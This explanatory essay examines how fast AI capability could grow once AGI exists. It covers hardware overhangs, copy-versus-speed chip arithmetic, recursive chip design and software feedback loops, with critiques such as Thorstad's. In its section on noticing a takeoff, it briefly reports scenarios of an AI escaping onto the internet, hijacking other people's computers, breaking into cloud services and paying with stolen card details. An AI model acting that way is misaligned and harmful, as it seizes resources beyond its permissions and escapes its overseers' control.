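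Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the surplus a "computing overhang". They expected that AIs could use it to copy themselves across the available machines until they outnumbered people, and that they might also think thousands or millions of times as fast as people. Salamon (2011) listed high serial speed first among four reasons to expect rapid progress after human-level AI, since software can move to any available hardware.

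However, running more copies and running faster need different hardware. A million spare chips of the kind the AGI already uses are enough to run a great many copies, but they can raise its speed only up to the limit described earlier. Any further speedup needs chips that are faster or better connected, and few of those may already exist.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

The best-known reasoning about overhangs began as a reply to a forecast by several writers, including Solomonoff, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They had argued that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discussed this argument. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because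 people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg explained what follows if the critics are wrong and if they are right.

If hardware is the limit:

1. Researchers can write the software about as soon as they have a machine able to run it.
2. They build the first AGI when they can just afford that machine, so it takes nearly all the hardware within their reach.
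3. They have little left over for copies or extra speed.
4. From then on, the AGI's total work grows only as fast as the supply of hardware.

If software is the limit:

1. Computers become powerful enough for an AGI, but nobody knows how to build one.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas.
3. When they find the last one, they can afford many times the hardware that one AGI needs.
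4. They can run many copies, or a faster or larger version, immediately.

The overhang grows exponentially with the delay. Suppose the price of computing halves every *d* years, and the software arrives *D* years after an AGI-sized machine became affordable. The same budget then buys 2^(*D*/*d*) such machines. If the price halves every 18 months, the budget buys enough hardware for ten AGIs after a five-year delay, about 100 after ten years, and about 1,000 after fifteen.

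Sandberg and Shulman concluded that growth would be gradual if AGI came early and would jump suddenly if it came late. Software optimists should expect an intelligence explosion that starts at the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing), while pessimists should expect a later and much sharper one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

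He and Shulman leaned towards the view that software was the limit on progress in AI. Better hardware had improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields hardware and performance were only weakly linked. Since 1970, hardware had become a billion times as capable and the number of people working in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. They explained this by arguing that some inventions have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. This evidence predates language models, which improved greatly as developers trained them on more hardware, so the case for a software limit looks weaker now than it did in 2010.

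A late jump also worried Sandberg more. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to neglect safety. Researchers could try to solve the software problem sooner, but he expected this to be very hard. They could try to slow hardware progress, though he doubted anyone would want to. They could also work on brain emulation, but emulations could benefit from an overhang too if the neuroscience took longer than the hardware.

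An early AGI is reassuring only if it comes early because of quick progress in software. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to another chapter of Bostrom's book, lists two effects of faster hardware progress: machine intelligence arrives sooner, and the overhang tends to be larger when it does. Shulman and Sandberg's rule compares different dates for the software, assuming that hardware improves at a given pace. If hardware improves faster than that, an AGI could be both early and sudden.

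#### Supercomputers and ordinary machines

Loosemore and Goertzel focused on *h*, the amount of hardware that one AGI needs. If the first AGI needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million, within a couple of years. If it ran on something much smaller, the explosion could start at full speed.

Loosemore and Goertzel cared about the hardware requirement mostly because it affects how quickly an AGI can be copied. Every generation of human experts has to learn its subject from the beginning, whereas the owners of an AGI that had mastered a field could clone it into a community of experts. Needing a supercomputer for each copy would slow the cloning, but they thought this would slow only the early stages of a takeoff, because hardware would become cheaper and the first AGIs would help improve it.

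The two cases have since moved closer together, because companies now build AI supercomputers from mass-produced chips. An AGI that needed 24,000 chips would occupy a very large machine by 2011 standards, but AI companies now lease clusters of that size in single contracts. The number of such clusters that one owner controls matters more.

#### Bostrom on buying hardware

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, Bostrom writes:

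rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

"Optimization power" is the effort put into improving the system, and "recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. He thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. Later, if demand from AI drove up prices, manufacturers might expand capacity quickly.

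Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, or a moderate one, lasting months or years, looked more likely than a slow one. His moderate range includes both hard and soft takeoffs as this text defines them. One participant in the reading group objected that hardware overhangs are one-off events that earlier systems have probably used up. The participant is right that an overhang is a one-off event, because once the owners have put all the existing chips to work, further growth has to wait for new ones. But a single thousandfold step could still be enough for a hard takeoff.

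### What 260,000 chips would buy

Suppose a company owns 260,000 H100s and has an AGI with the same size and layout as Llama 3 70B. An AGI is unlikely to be that small, but the example shows how a company can divide a large stock of hardware between speeding up each copy and running more copies. One chain of thought in this model runs fastest on 26 chips, according to the simple formula for delays between chips, so the company can form 10,000 groups of 26, each with its own copy of the weights. A chain in any group runs at 235 tokens per second, about ten times as fast as it would run on one chip if one chip could hold the weights.

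In the ideal case, each group can also run about 300 chains at once, since the chains share each reading of the weights. This number doesn't depend on the group's size, because extra chips cut the time for reading and for arithmetic by the same factor.

The table shows four ways to divide the 260,000 chips under these ideal conditions. Each chain is in effect a separate copy of the AGI.

| Chips per group | Groups | Tokens per second in each chain | Chains at once | Total tokens per second |
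|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hypothetical) | 260,000 | 24 | 78 million | 1.8 billion |
| 4 | 65,000 | 89 | 19.5 million | 1.7 billion |
| 26 | 10,000 | 235 | 3 million | 0.7 billion |
| 100 | 2,600 | 162 | 0.8 million | 0.1 billion |

Moving from groups of four chips to groups of 26 makes each chain 2.6 times as fast but cuts the total work by about 60 per cent. Groups larger than 26 make every chain slower. A company with 26 chips could therefore run a chain at 235 tokens per second, the same speed as the company with 260,000 chips, which could use the rest only to run more copies.

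If better links increased the size of the fastest group from 26 chips to 260, the company could still form a thousand such groups, and it would have to use nearly all its hardware for copies.

#### How many copies would really fit

Three million fast copies is too many to expect in practice, because every extra chain adds data to the messages between chips. By Erdil's estimate, running 100 chains on an eight-chip machine can add about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token, so the delay can add about 5 milliseconds to each token, which takes only 4.3 milliseconds at top speed. Running 100 chains could therefore cut the speed of each by more than half.

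Long memories reduce the number further. If each chain of the AGI needed the 36 gigabytes that Mistral Large 2 stores for 100,000 earlier tokens, ten chains would add 4.2 milliseconds to every pass of a 26-chip group, and each would run at about 118 tokens per second. The company could fit more chains into the same memory, but an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory, so a group with full memories could produce at most about 40 tokens per second in each chain.

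With ten chains per group, the company would have 100,000 copies of its AGI, each running somewhat faster than on an ordinary four-chip setup. Suppose the company previously had 1,000 human researchers, each copy does as much as one of them, and each tenfold increase in researchers makes progress five times as fast, as in the earlier example of copies getting in each other's way. The company would then progress about 25 times as fast, provided its experiments kept up. That could well be a hard takeoff, but it would come from having a hundred times as many researchers.

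Those experiments would need chips too. If the company kept half its chips for them, it could still run 50,000 copies at the same speed.

### Whether earlier systems have already used the hardware

Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning assumes that an AGI needs a fixed amount of hardware, but developers can often make up for poor software with more computing power. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* therefore argues that an overhang would require researchers to "leave money on the table". It calls a rapid expansion implausible, since any AI that showed promise would probably already be running near the limit of the available hardware.

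A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* raised the same objection. If hardware was cheap and useful and could partly replace good software, it would be surprising if the developers hadn't already bought a lot of it. The first AGI would then be an inefficient program running on a huge machine, with no spare chips to expand onto. A slightly weaker system would have run on the same chips shortly before, so the AGI would be one more improvement rather than a sudden jump.

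Whether this is right depends on how large the last software improvement is. Suppose that, with present software, an AGI would need ten times as many chips as the richest company has. If each advance halves the requirement, the company can build its first AGI after four advances, but that AGI would use five eighths of the chips, leaving too few for a second. After six more advances, the company could run about a hundred. If each advance takes six months, that would be three years after the first AGI.

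Now suppose one new idea cuts the requirement a thousandfold. The first AGI needs 1 per cent of the company's chips, so a hundred can run at once. An AI built just before the discovery couldn't have used the hardware this way, because it lacked the idea. The company ends up with the same number of AGIs in both cases, but here it may have only days to adjust instead of years.

The reading group discussed how likely such a discovery is. One participant thought the right algorithm might be so different from ordinary machine learning that it wouldn't work at all until someone had every part of it. The same participant recognised that anyone who expects a jump for this reason has to explain why the algorithm would appear suddenly, which spare hardware alone doesn't explain. Another thought that a single key insight could complete a large project but rarely does. People learn language from far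 less text than language models are trained on, so there are probably large improvements still to find, though they may well arrive in many small steps.

#### The last few tasks

A jump is also possible without a single great discovery, because a system that can do almost every task may still be unable to make good use of much of its hardware. Tadepalli's formula implies that if people still have to do a tenth of the tasks in a research project, and no task can substitute for another, extra copies of the AI can raise output at most tenfold. Once the AI can do every task, this limit disappears, and chips that would have been useless to the project a month earlier can contribute.

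This is a good reply to the claim that weaker systems will already have gained everything the hardware can offer. Those systems may have used the chips, but to answer customers' questions and do routine programming, which are worth less to the company than research. The speed of the change still depends on how quickly the AI learns the last tasks. If it takes two years to go from nine tenths of the tasks to nearly all of them, research speeds up over those two years.

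### Turning over a training cluster

Today's AI developers have another source of spare hardware, which was not part of the 2010 argument. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Even if developers have barely enough hardware to train the first AGI, they may be able to run many copies of it on the same machines as soon as training ends.

Silverton Consulting's *FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff*, a consultant's blog post, suggests that one AGI might need between a hundredth and a thousandth of the infrastructure that trained it. The post gives no calculation for this, but it isn't hard to make one. A model does about two operations per weight for each token it writes. Training takes roughly three times as many per token, because it also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The arithmetic needed to train a model on *D* tokens would therefore let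 it write 3*D* tokens. If training took *t* seconds and each copy writes *s* tokens per second, the cluster can run

3*D*/(*ts*)

copies while working equally hard. The size of the model cancels out.

Suppose a company trains its AGI on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same cluster could then generate about 5.8 million tokens per second, enough for about 116,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The real number would be much lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. If they did only a tenth as much, the cluster could run about 11,600 copies. The AGI might also need to make many attempts at each problem to reach human quality. The full procedure in the programming experiment described earlier used about 127 times as many tokens as a single attempt. If the AGI needed that many more tokens too, the cluster could support only about 90 AGIs.

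Even the low end of the range from 90 to 116,000 is a substantial overhang. This weakens the link between an early AGI and a gradual takeoff. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an AGI limited by hardware would need nearly all of its makers' machines to run. But if training strains the budget instead, the makers can have little hardware to spare before the AGI exists and plenty afterwards.

The cluster also becomes free at about the time the AGI is ready. The cluster's owners would have to postpone training the next model, and they might not want to if a competitor was close behind. They would also need software for running the AGI at scale, but a company that already serves earlier models to customers would have most of it.

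A training cluster helps less with speed. If it has the same kind of chips the company already used to run its models, it offers more of them, but the group of chips that runs a model fastest is still the same size. An AGI that started on the economical setups described earlier might become about twice as fast. The gain would be larger only if the cluster had better chips or links than the machines the company normally used to run models.

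### Buying more, slowly and in public

Carmack didn't believe in a fast takeoff, mainly because he expected the first AGI to need thousands of AI chips. He said that renting even a thousand together was difficult, and that data centres take years to build. He had heard of one whose builders wired the network wrongly and took a month to fix it. An AGI would also depend closely on particular chips and connections, so nobody could simply move it to whatever machines were free.

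He was partly responding to a different scenario, in which an AI escapes onto the internet and takes over other people's computers. An owner who wants to expand an AGI has engineers to prepare the machines and permission to use them. The delays apply to anyone who needs new data centres, as the waiting times for hardware in 2026 confirm, but not to an owner whose chips are already in a suitable building.

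Carmack's own estimates allow for a large jump on existing machines. He thought a human-level AGI might run as a "clan" of 128 minds sharing the same thousands of chips, for much the same reason that many chains can share one reading of the weights. If a clan needed 2,600 chips, the company with 260,000 could run 100 clans, or 12,800 minds. Few organisations could have done that when he spoke, so his objection was stronger then.

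He also expected AGI to need fewer than six more key insights, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope, and the finished program to have only tens of thousands of lines of code. If so, the hardware could be ready long before the last insight, and Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning would predict a sudden jump. Carmack might answer that a new AGI would still have to learn from experience, as a child does. That would delay the first useful one, but its owners could copy it once it had learnt. He imagined people using a website to request five copies of the same AI worker for a video meeting.

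#### Whether anyone would notice

Some people expect a soft takeoff because it would be hard to buy so much specialised hardware in secret. Silverton Consulting reports this argument and replies that an AGI could break into cloud services, pay with stolen card details or improve its own software until it needed no more hardware. Loosemore and Goertzel thought a secret AGI project was unlikely anyway, because such work needs large teams that share information widely. But a visible takeoff can still be fast. To slow it, other people would have to understand what the purchases meant and be able to respond, and a government that saw a company order a million chips might decide to help pay for them instead.

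A company moving its own chips from one task to another would be much harder to notice. Outsiders might see slower service, higher prices or a delay to the next model, all of which have ordinary explanations. Institutions would also have less time to react than they would during two years of construction, because a company can reassign its servers over a weekend.

### Which case the AI industry of 2026 resembles

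The AI industry in 2026 looks more like Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case than their software-limited one. During the shortage in March, developers were not waiting for ideas while cheap machines piled up. Even in late November, when some servers went unsold, there were probably few idle chips compared with those in use, since the main rent indices stayed fairly stable.

Many of those chips already run AI models. Erdil wrote in 2025 that running language models had come to cost about as much in total as training them, and in some cases more. This supports the predecessor objection, since the first AGI would arrive in data centres already full of capable systems. It also means the chips, buildings and software for running large models are in place. If the AGI resembles its predecessors, its owners can replace the older models with it much as they now introduce a new model.

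A company that ran 100,000 copies of a nearly human-level system could therefore have 100,000 AGIs soon after finishing the first. If the AGI needed ten times as many chips per copy, the company could have 10,000. The gain would be the difference between what the AGIs do and what the older systems were doing on the same chips. It might be modest for answering customers' questions and very large for research that the older systems couldn't finish without people.

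The stock of hardware that could make one AGI much faster is smaller than the stock that could run copies of it. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, for example, depends on wafer-sized chips, and OpenAI planned to admit more customers only as capacity grew. A company moving its AGI to such chips would have to take them from existing users or order more. It could run thousands of copies on the machines it already had, but a tenfold gain in speed would depend on how many wafer-sized chips it had reserved before the AGI was finished.

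## When faster AGIs design faster hardware

Once an AGI is running on the fastest chips available, it stays at that speed until someone makes better ones. If the AGI designs the better chips itself, the speedup can repeat, because each new set of chips lets it think faster and finish the next design sooner. How far this goes depends on how long each round takes and whether later rounds get shorter.

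### Four years to infinity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this loop the "speed explosion". Suppose processor speed doubles every two years while humans do the design work, and then AGIs that think at human speed take over. Their first doubling also takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to

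2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

with no limit on the number of doublings before that date. The tenth doubling, which brings the AGIs to 1,024 times their original speed, takes about a day and a half. Chalmers didn't take the infinity literally, because physics limits how fast anything can compute. But he thought it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

A factory still has to make each new chip, and faster designers don't by themselves make the factory faster. If manufacturing adds one year to every round, *n* doublings take *n* + 4(1 − 1/2^*n*) years.

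| Doublings | Speed | Years elapsed, no delay | Years elapsed, one-year delay | Length of the latest round with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 3 | 3 years |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 5 | 2 years |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 6.5 | 18 months |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 7.75 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1,024× | just under 4 | 14 | just over 12 months |

Ten doublings now take 14 years, and no round takes less than one year. A thousandfold gain in 14 years would be astonishing, but it would still be a soft takeoff. If the delay were only a month, the first five doublings would take a little over four years and the next five about six and a half months. In that case, a slow start would lead to a hard takeoff.

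The delay might also shrink. If each generation of AGIs cut it by a fifth, the delays would total no more than five years, and the infinite series of generations would finish within nine. To sustain the explosion, the AGIs would therefore have to keep speeding up the factories as well as the design work.

#### Where the two years come from

Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff and quotes a short version from Yudkowsky's *Staring at the Singularity* (1996). Yudkowsky made the same argument to a futurist mailing list in a November 1996 email titled *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He wrote that nobody needed greater intelligence to get there, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

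Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why computer power should double every two *subjective* years. The second objection is more serious here. Computers had improved on a regular schedule while people designed them, but that schedule also included time for experiments, factory building and the sales that paid for the next round. Speeding up only the designers would not necessarily shorten the schedule in proportion.

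Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling every two years and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Bandwidth has grown a great deal since, but it still limits how fast a single chip can run a language model. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

Solomonoff's own loop works differently. Solomonoff let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at one. If the community spends money on new machines at a rate *R*, then

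d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that money buys more artificial scientists as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives *Rx* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and so

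d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because the growth rate depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. In Solomonoff's main example, 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain cost $100 million in total, and the community spends $10 million a year, so *R* is 0.1. The community then becomes infinite after about 11 years. It takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to go from ten times to a hundred times its original size.

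These equations describe a growing number of copies on ever cheaper machines, with no single mind thinking faster. They therefore don't need premise 1, but they are subject to the problem that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Solomonoff also warned that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped applying. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers replaced valves with transistors and then with integrated circuits, and his expectation that new technologies would continue the trend rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

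### Can an AGI always turn to hardware?

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an AGI that understood its own design but found its software too complex to improve "could always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". They thought that a substrate with a thousand times the clock speed would be enough for a significant intelligence explosion, and that moving to faster hardware was probably the quickest way for an AGI to become more intelligent.

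Clock speeds had stopped rising quickly several years before the paper was written. Desktop processors reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest now run at a little over 6. If clock speeds had doubled every two years from 2004 to 2026, they would have reached nearly 8,000 gigahertz.

The main obstacle is heat. A chip's power consumption rises roughly in proportion to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock rate without overheating the chip. When they could no longer lower the voltage much, higher clock rates meant more heat. Engineers continued to fit more transistors on each chip, but used them for extra processors and more fast memory, which mostly increase throughput.

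Language models have sped up only slowly on successive chips. By Erdil's estimates, the top speed of Llama 3 70B is about 45 per cent higher on Nvidia's H100 than on the V100, which came out about five years earlier. At that pace, serial speed doubles roughly every nine years rather than every two. AGIs that started at human speed would need nine years for the first doubling and about 19 for the infinite series of doublings, not counting manufacturing time.

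This may be unfair to Loosemore and Goertzel, because chip makers mostly aimed for throughput, which most of their customers wanted. Designers who put serial speed first have done much better, as Cerebras has with its wafer-sized chips.

An AGI also doesn't need a thousandfold faster clock to think a thousand times as fast. A chip running a language model spends most of its cycles waiting for data or working on other users' requests. If each of Llama 3 70B's 320 exchanges per token took only 50 nanoseconds, as on the specialised computer mentioned earlier, and nothing else took any time, the model would produce about 60,000 tokens per second, more than a thousand times a typical speed today.

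So an AGI stuck on software could probably find large gains in hardware. But each gain would require a different invention, often with a new manufacturing method, and nobody has shown that the inventions would come at regular intervals. An AGI might become ten times as fast with one new design and then wait years for the next. It would also have to learn from experiments, and Loosemore and Goertzel themselves expected it to need a hardware research laboratory, where some of the work might be slow.

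### Three loops with different delays

AI could improve more than chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three loops that could each speed up AI progress. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled.

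| Loop | What AIs would do | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and ways of making them | Months to change a factory, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
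| Chip production | Build and run more factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 times on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues stress that these figures are very rough. The odds also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They rise to 75 per cent when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to 90 per cent when all three do.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research going into it more than doubles what comes out, so that each doubling arrives sooner than the last. The chip production loop meets this condition most easily, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots raises output above double. Although this loop is likely to accelerate, Davidson and colleagues expect it to start slowly because factories take so long to build.

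They also expect the software loop to start first. AI companies have all the data on how their own researchers work, and that work happens entirely on computers. Chip engineers work for other companies and often pass their skills from master to apprentice, so AI developers would find it harder to collect training data. Robots would have to learn a very wide range of physical work, from mining to factory maintenance.

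The year-long delay in the earlier calculation is close to Davidson and colleagues' estimate for chips. Factories can begin making a new design within weeks, but need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, judging by how quickly Nvidia's AI sales have doubled. The delay might be shorter for a single AGI that runs fastest on 26 chips, because it needs only the first 26, though engineers would still have to test the design and move the AGI's software to the new chips. With a delay of three months per round, ten doublings would take six and a half years instead of 14. If the chips were meant for thousands of copies of the AGI, the delay would be closer to a year.

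The chip technology loop wouldn't necessarily make any one AGI much faster. Davidson and colleagues base its millionfold limit on the least energy an ordinary computing operation can use. About a hundredfold of that improvement is possible within the present approach to making chips. If a chip does the same work with a hundredth of the energy, its owners can run many more copies of an AGI from the same power station. But each copy thinks faster only if engineers also reduce the time it spends accessing memory and passing messages.

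The delays might shorten as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues cite fruit flies as evidence that computing matter can multiply quickly, since a population of flies, brains included, can double in about a day. They add that nobody can load new software onto a fly's brain, and that more flexible machines might take longer to copy themselves. Today's chip factories are very far from matching either the flies or such machines.

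### Getting more from the chips already installed

The software loop can start fastest because it doesn't need new chips. If a model needs less arithmetic per token, the same chips can run more copies of it. A better training method produces a more capable model from the same training cluster. After training, engineers can also improve how a model uses tools or checks its work, sometimes within days.

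Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how quickly and how much an AI company's AIs could improve its software if its computing power stayed constant. It assumes the company has replaced every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human.

In their model, the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software. Better AIs do more research, which makes still better AIs. Three quantities mainly determine the result:

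- The initial speed-up in software progress when the AIs take over. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The exponent *p*, which is at most one, accounts for the diminishing returns from adding parallel researchers and from thinking more without running more experiments. As the software improves, *r* falls steadily, reaching zero when the software can improve no further.

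This example uses the median values. Software has recently doubled in quality about every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes 11 days. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls below one after five or six doublings, so progress accelerates for about two months and then slows. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.6, the first year brings 20 to 23 doublings, which would take five to six years at the recent pace of four a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and half to added computing power, so this software progress equals nearly three years of overall AI progress.

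They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from the full ranges. They put the chance of at least three years of overall progress at about 60 per cent within one year and about 40 per cent within four months. For ten years of progress, they put the chances at about 20 per cent within one year and about 10 per cent within four months. They thought thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

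These estimates rest on several guesses. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. They assumed that thought can replace experiments with an elasticity of one, a value between the two conflicting estimates described earlier. If the true value is near zero, a fixed supply of computing power would prevent most of the gain. They also assumed that nobody pauses to check whether the new AIs are safe. Holding computing power constant, however, is conservative, because a company in this position would surely buy more.

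The AIs in this scenario also begin at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden don't explain how the AIs reach that speed, which the hardware argument would have to establish. Software progress then adds little speed and mostly makes the AIs more numerous and better at thinking. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give a thousand times as many copies, each thinking only four times as fast but significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times.

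### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but argues that no one has given good reason to expect accelerating growth far beyond it. He warns against extending a steep curve too far. In 1960, researchers fitted such a curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

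#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and later catches take longer. Pharmaceutical companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 despite an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. He argues that using AGIs as researchers doesn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

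The eighteen-fold fall slows a hardware loop less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, engineers doubled the number of transistors about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If doubling an AGI's speed got harder at the same rate, the rounds would take 2, 1.14, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of four. In general, if each doubling takes *g* times as much research as the last, the total is 4/(2 − *g*) years. The loop stops accelerating only when *g* reaches two.

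Davidson and colleagues likewise estimate that each doubling of total hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which is nearly the same rate expressed differently. But both figures include spending on equipment and experiments, which faster thinkers wouldn't automatically have more of. They also measure transistor counts or the price of computing rather than serial speed, which has improved much more slowly.

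The case for continued growth in intelligence itself is weaker. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that progress stays this easy. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design computers.

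Chalmers had considered diminishing returns. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. He replied that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That is a good reply if the AGIs can get that speed by other means, such as better chips.

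#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Better hardware requires mines, power plants, factories and specialised machines, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

This is right about "overnight", and the one-year delay in the table shows why, but growth still continued at about one doubling a year. Davidson and colleagues add that the slowest parts of chip research, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small share of progress, so AIs could make good progress on the faster parts while looking for ways to shorten the rest. This is plausible for chip design but less convincing for factory building, where a missing machine can delay everything else.

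Thorstad's examples of physical limits are chips that overheat, factories that cost billions of dollars and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are serious obstacles to making ordinary chips much denser, but they leave room for better links between chips, memory closer to the processors and other designs that reduce waiting. Thorstad also argues mainly against growth by many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not pose a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold gain in speed might be such a jump, but the thousandfold gain in Loosemore and Goertzel's example probably isn't.

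#### What more computing has bought so far

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance. For example, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plotted the ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years and found a nearly straight line, although computing power and the quality of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

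This result looks worse than it is because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Chalmers made the general point that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

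Speed is easier to measure. An AGI that produces ten times as many tokens per second is ten times as fast on any scale, so the speed explosion partly avoids this objection. The objection still applies to estimates of how much more the faster AGI will discover.

### Months for software, years for chips

Only the software loop could plausibly go through several rounds within months. Even for that loop, Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because training a new model takes about three months and computing power is limited. Improvements made after training take less time, but AIs would eventually run out of good ones.

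The chip technology loop could produce a faster AGI within months if its first improvement were a new design that existing factories could make. Going through the loop several times would take years, unless the AGIs also made manufacturing much faster. The chip production loop would take years even the first time. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a software explosion comes first and improves technology enough to make the other two loops fast as well. In another scenario they consider plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories.

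None of the fast possibilities relies on hardware alone. In the original five-week picture, the owners only added machines, without anyone changing the AGI or inventing anything. The software loop changes the AGI while it runs on the same machines. The chip technology loop could leave the AGI's software nearly unchanged, as Loosemore and Goertzel suggested, but every round requires new inventions as well as new chips. Chip production comes closest to adding hardware without inventing anything, but it would take years and would mostly give the owners more copies of the AGI.
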